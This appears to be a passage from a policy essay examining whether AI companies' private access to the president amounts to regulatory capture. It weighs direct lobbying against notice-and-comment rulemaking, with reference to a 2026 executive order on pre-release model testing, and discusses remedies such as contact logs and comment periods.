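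Early theorists such as the economist George Stigler worried about industries that seek regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Most complaints about AI companies at the White House are of this second kind, although there was little federal AI regulation to weaken. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture if voters have endorsed it than if an agency starts it alone. Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, so a company's call that persuades him to drop a new AI order is harder to describe as capture than the same call to a career regulator.

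Wei, Ezell and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts about how the industry was trying to influence American policy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials attend to | 15 |
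| Advocacy: taking part directly in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who advise officials | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. Their main fear was weak regulation or none, rather than rules that shut out start-ups. The counts show how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how well it works, and the interviews took place a year before Trump returned to office. Interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one nearly all of them shared. This disagreement about what the public interest is would make capture hard to prove. *Big AI's Regulatory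 Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a harsher view, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### The argument in four premises

A critic can object to direct access without proving capture. The argument needs four premises:

1. Private conversations with the president and senior officials change decisions about AI.
2. Those changes favor companies over the public.
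3. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would produce better decisions.
4. Direct access has no advantages that make up for the harm.

### Do private conversations change decisions?

Trump's dislike of regulation does not show that he would have made the same decisions without direct access, because it does not explain the timing in May 2026. He presumably disliked regulation just as much on the Wednesday, when the invitations to the signing went out, as on the Thursday, when he called it off. In between, Sacks phoned him. Wiles told others that the call had persuaded him, according to Hindustan Times. Trump may also have looked closely at the draft only that morning, in which case the call may have mattered less.

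The two explanations can also both be true, since a president who already half agrees is easier to persuade. This limits what a caller can achieve, and nothing suggests that a phone call could have made Trump support licensing.

The cancellation had a modest effect. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the review shortened from 90 days to 30. Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's author, called the signed order "almost exactly similar" to the leaked draft, in a post quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. He considered it a significant loss for Sacks's side.

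The August plan for an industry-funded standards body is stronger evidence, because Trump never returned to it after talking to Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk. Both cases became public because officials who had wanted a different result talked to reporters. If a conversation stopped an idea before staff had written anything down, the public would probably never learn of it, so the known cases may understate the effect of private access. Such access can at least delay a plan and change its terms, and it can probably stop one.

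### Do the changes favor companies over the public?

Developers were on both sides of the main disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the May order, and Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that several chief executives who could not attend the signing had signaled support. The cancellation therefore helped some companies and hurt others. Commerce's June restrictions on Anthropic's models also hurt a frontier developer.

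Sacks thinks the danger comes from the companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei then published a statement that stressed Anthropic's work with the government and its support for a national standard (Nextgov 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*).

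The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker in a long post on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his examples, which include exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Sacks said a federal regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them must follow food safety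 rules.

Sacks's accusation also fails to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. No federal rule shuts out small developers, so there is no policy shift to explain, and the exemptions are evidence against the motive he alleges. His concern still has some basis, because a start-up that outgrew the exemptions would face the full cost of testing just as it became a serious competitor, and staff at the largest companies would probably help design the tests. The LessWrong post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes the opposite tactic, in which an industry complains of capture to block regulation. Sacks could be doing this, since his firm invests in AI companies, but his financial interest does not show that he is insincere.

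Vice President Vance expressed a similar suspicion in September with his "Trojan horse" remark. He did not say which companies he meant or what he thought they would gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*.

It is also unclear whether the May cancellation harmed the public. The order's supporters thought the review would protect banks and utilities from hackers. Sacks feared that it would become compulsory, and people with different politics agreed that it might. Ball thought it was a step toward licensing. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* describes the signed order as building the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system, which its author welcomed. Whether Trump's hesitation served the public depends on whether licensing would be good.

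Disagreement within the industry does not mean that anyone spoke for people outside it. The secret framework for reviewing models is a better example of harm than the canceled signing. The large companies at the August briefing accepted the secrecy, while small developers and more than 25 advocacy groups objected without success. But as far as anyone knows, officials chose to keep the text private and no company asked them to. Some individual decisions favored certain companies over the public, but the record does not show a general pattern.

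### Would rulemaking do better?

Businesses also file the most substantive comments on AI, and some older research found that their comments had the most effect on final rules. But Tran and colleagues cite computational studies that found weak links at best between what commenters ask for and what rules contain. If comments rarely change much, inviting more people to write them will not by itself shift influence away from companies.

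In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He adds that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies avoid it and rely on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. These are reasons to doubt rulemaking, but not to prefer direct access. Dickinson does not favor White House deals, and would leave most problems to long-standing general law on matters such as fraud, contracts and injuries.

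A rule on frontier models could also go out of date before it took effect. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that companies update their models almost weekly, and that many legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein, counted six model releases in one three-month span. Agencies may also lack the authority to act. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether an old statute covers AI.

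These are serious objections, but rulemaking's main advantage holds even when influence is unequal. An agency has to publish the text, apply it to every company that fits the definition and give reasons that a judge can test. A company can still get an exemption, but its competitors can see it and challenge it. In August 2026, by contrast, a small developer could not read the framework under which officials were reviewing its rivals' models.

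Agencies can also move faster than the four-year average that GAO found. The Federal Communications Commission proposed a voluntary security label for internet-connected devices in August 2023 and adopted it seven months later, in March 2024. However, the label was less contentious than a review of frontier models, and the commission did not have to send its rules to OIRA at the time.

Rulemaking is probably better for questions that change slowly and affect every developer, such as which incidents companies must report or who counts as an independent auditor. It is a poor way to deal with a dangerous flaw that researchers have just found in one model. It also would not end private lobbying, because companies can talk to officials before a proposal appears and to the president at any time.

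### Do speed, secrecy or elections make up for the harm?

Direct dealing is fast. Trump signed an order within two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos, and Commerce withdrew its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days. But Frazier and Rozenshtein think AI policy now depends on whoever spoke to the president last. They warn that without an agreed process, the government would respond to a major AI-enabled attack with "whatever a White House under immense political pressure can cook up in short order".

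They borrow Ball's description of the existing system of back-channel access as "opaque and essentially lawless". But Ball did not see the order as the solution. On 26 June, when OpenAI was limiting access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. He thought the voluntary program had become compulsory in practice. A company can get a quick answer under such a system, but it cannot know in advance what the answer will be or whether a competitor would get the same one.

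Some conversations have to be private. Publishing the tests the government uses to find out whether a model can attack a power grid would help attackers, and developers need to discuss unreleased models without informing their rivals. These reasons justify secrecy about the tests and their results, but they don't explain why officials would hide the general criteria for choosing models, or who asked them for what. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress.

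The most developed defense of presidential control is *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001), which Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as a law professor after working in President Clinton's White House. She argues that voters can follow what a president does far more easily than what a bureaucracy does, and can reward or blame the president for it. She also argues that a president has a national constituency, while congressional committees and interest groups answer to narrower ones, and that one person can act with an energy and consistency that Congress and the agencies lack.

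By this argument, Trump can legitimately overrule his aides on AI. He openly took responsibility for postponing the May order, and anyone who cares about the subject knows he opposes federal regulation. He cannot run again, but Kagan thinks second-term presidents still care about public opinion because it affects their successors and their place in history. She concedes that any single regulatory decision has only a small effect on how voters judge a president.

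Kagan's defense of presidential control makes an exception for involvement that presidents keep hidden, because secrecy gives them "greater freedom to play to parochial interests". She contrasts President Reagan, who usually tried to keep White House influence over agencies confidential, with Clinton, who gave agencies public instructions and claimed the results as his own. Trump's public refusal to sign in May fits the model she defends, but his private calls with Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk in August and the unpublished framework do not. So her theory supports presidential control of AI policy while counting against much of how companies now influence it.

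Critics think Kagan was too optimistic even about open control. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) argues that she was right about the benefits but, as Trump's first term showed, wrong about the risks, because only the agency has a lasting commitment to the statute Congress passed. Kovacs (2021), in *From Presidential Administration to Bureaucratic Dictatorship*, objects on constitutional grounds, arguing that Kagan's reading of the statutes let her avoid asking whether presidents were usurping power. Kagan also assumed that Congress, courts and interest groups would keep competing with the president for influence. That assumption is weaker when a policy rests on an executive order or a voluntary promise, which leaves courts and commenters little to do.

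### The May plan as a proposed rule

Suppose that on 21 May 2026 Trump had skipped the signing ceremony, Commerce had published the same plan as a proposed rule, and everyone had lobbied just as they did. The plan allowed for up to 90 days of government access to a covered model before release. Because it was voluntary, Commerce would not have needed to show that it could force anyone to take part.

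| Contact | Where the public could have found it |
|---|---|
| Officials brief companies two days before publication | Probably nowhere, since early meetings can stay private |
| Companies ask for 14 days instead of 90 | In the docket, if they filed comments; after a private meeting, perhaps in a summary |
| Companies meet OIRA about the draft | In OIRA's log |
| Bannon and his allies ask for compulsory testing | In the docket, if they filed their letter as a comment |
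| Sacks phones Trump | Nowhere |
| Trump tells the Commerce Secretary what he wants | Probably nowhere |

Sacks's call would have left no record because Clinton's order on regulatory review covers approaches to the president's advisers but not to the president, and no law requires either man to record a conversation. Under *Costle*, Trump's own talk with the Commerce Secretary would probably have stayed private too.

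The call would still have had different consequences under rulemaking. If Trump had then wanted 30 days, Commerce would have had to explain, with evidence, why 30 days was enough to test a model. Someone would probably have commented that voluntary reviews tend to become compulsory, and supporters of the plan and the companies that wanted 14 days could have responded. If Trump had wanted to kill the plan, Commerce could have withdrawn the proposal with a brief explanation or left it unfinished, as it did with the 2024 proposal on large training runs. The public would have known what he had stopped, but not who had persuaded him to stop it.

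The rule would also have come too late for the summer's decisions. A 60-day comment period would have ended on 20 July. By then Commerce had restricted and then released Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had held back and then launched GPT-5.6. Officials would still have improvised with the same letters and requests, because nothing else would have been in force. The proposal would, however, have given the public a better record of the argument over review periods.

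### Logs, comment periods and other remedies

The most direct remedy would be a public log of everyone outside the government who contacts the president or his senior staff about a pending executive order. If Congress required one, the White House would object that it interfered with the president's ability to get candid advice. Courts have tended to avoid the question. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read the advisory committee law narrowly to exclude the lawyers' association that advised presidents on judicial nominees. Three justices would have held it unconstitutional to apply the law there.

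In a closer parallel, the Sierra Club and Judicial Watch sued to find out whether energy executives had effectively been members of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force in 2001. In 2004 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to take more care not to burden the White House. A year later the appeals court in Washington dismissed the case, holding that outsiders without a vote or veto do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee.

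Congress could reasonably defend a disclosure law by citing *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that took custody of President Nixon's papers, finding that the law did not stop the presidency from doing its work. A log of names, dates and subjects, published after the president signs, would intrude less. It might survive a court challenge if it left out what people said and exempted national security matters.

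Putting the duty on the companies would be safer. Congress could drop the 20 percent test for anyone who contacts the president on an employer's behalf and require a report within days. The objection would then rest on the First Amendment right to petition the government, but in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for people paid to lobby Congress. Calls like Altman's or Zuckerberg's would be reported under this change, though one like Sacks's might not be if he spoke only for himself.

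A president could also publish a log voluntarily, as Obama and Biden did with most visitor records. That raises no constitutional problem, but the next president can stop publishing it.

Comment periods for executive orders face a harder objection, because Congress probably cannot make presidents consult the public before giving instructions the Constitution entitles them to give. Congress has more room to require consultation when an order uses power that Congress granted. Trade law, for example, requires a public hearing before the president can impose certain tariffs to protect an industry from imports. Under *Franklin*, Congress could also try to extend the Administrative Procedure Act to the president expressly. But the June 2026 order mostly told agencies what to do, so a comment requirement limited to statutory powers might have missed most of it. A president could also avoid the requirement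 by giving the same instructions in a memorandum or a meeting.

A more practical version would ask for comments on the documents that agencies write under an order. In November 2023 the White House budget office published draft guidance on federal agencies' use of AI and took comments for about a month before finishing it in March 2024. The agencies designing the 2026 review framework had only 60 days, but they could have posted a draft for two weeks, though they would have needed to withhold any classified parts. The constitutional objection is weak because Congress can impose procedures on agencies.

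Some scholars would use courts to encourage openness about presidential influence over agencies. *Controlling Presidential Control* outlines disclosure rules and ways for courts to reward agencies that disclose this influence. Kagan also proposed changes to judicial review that would give presidents a reason to act in public. One concerned courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but *Loper Bright* ended that deference. Courts could still give weight to a publicly stated presidential priority when they review an agency's reasons. The objection is that judges would be policing how presidents talk to their own officials, which *Costle* discouraged. Judicial review also wouldn't reach a voluntary accord, because there is no agency decision to review.

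Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that stability will have to come from Congress. Vance similarly said that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any system of regulation so that it would "stick". De Mooy describes two bills that would help. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would make Commerce tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle than a constitutional challenge. Congress has ample power to regulate a national industry, so the most likely challenge would come from companies arguing that compulsory disclosure violated their freedom of speech.

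Ball's 2025 proposal would rely less on officials' judgment. Several competing private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Because the scheme is optional and the government could withdraw a body's authority, it is less open to the constitutional objection that Congress cannot hand government power to private groups without supervision. Ball includes safeguards meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, but it is unclear whether these would work.

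Wei and colleagues recommend more technical experts in government, independent funding for AI research, and better access for civil society groups. None of these measures raises a constitutional problem. They would not stop a chief executive from phoning the president, but they would give aides who had relied on the companies to explain AI other people to consult.
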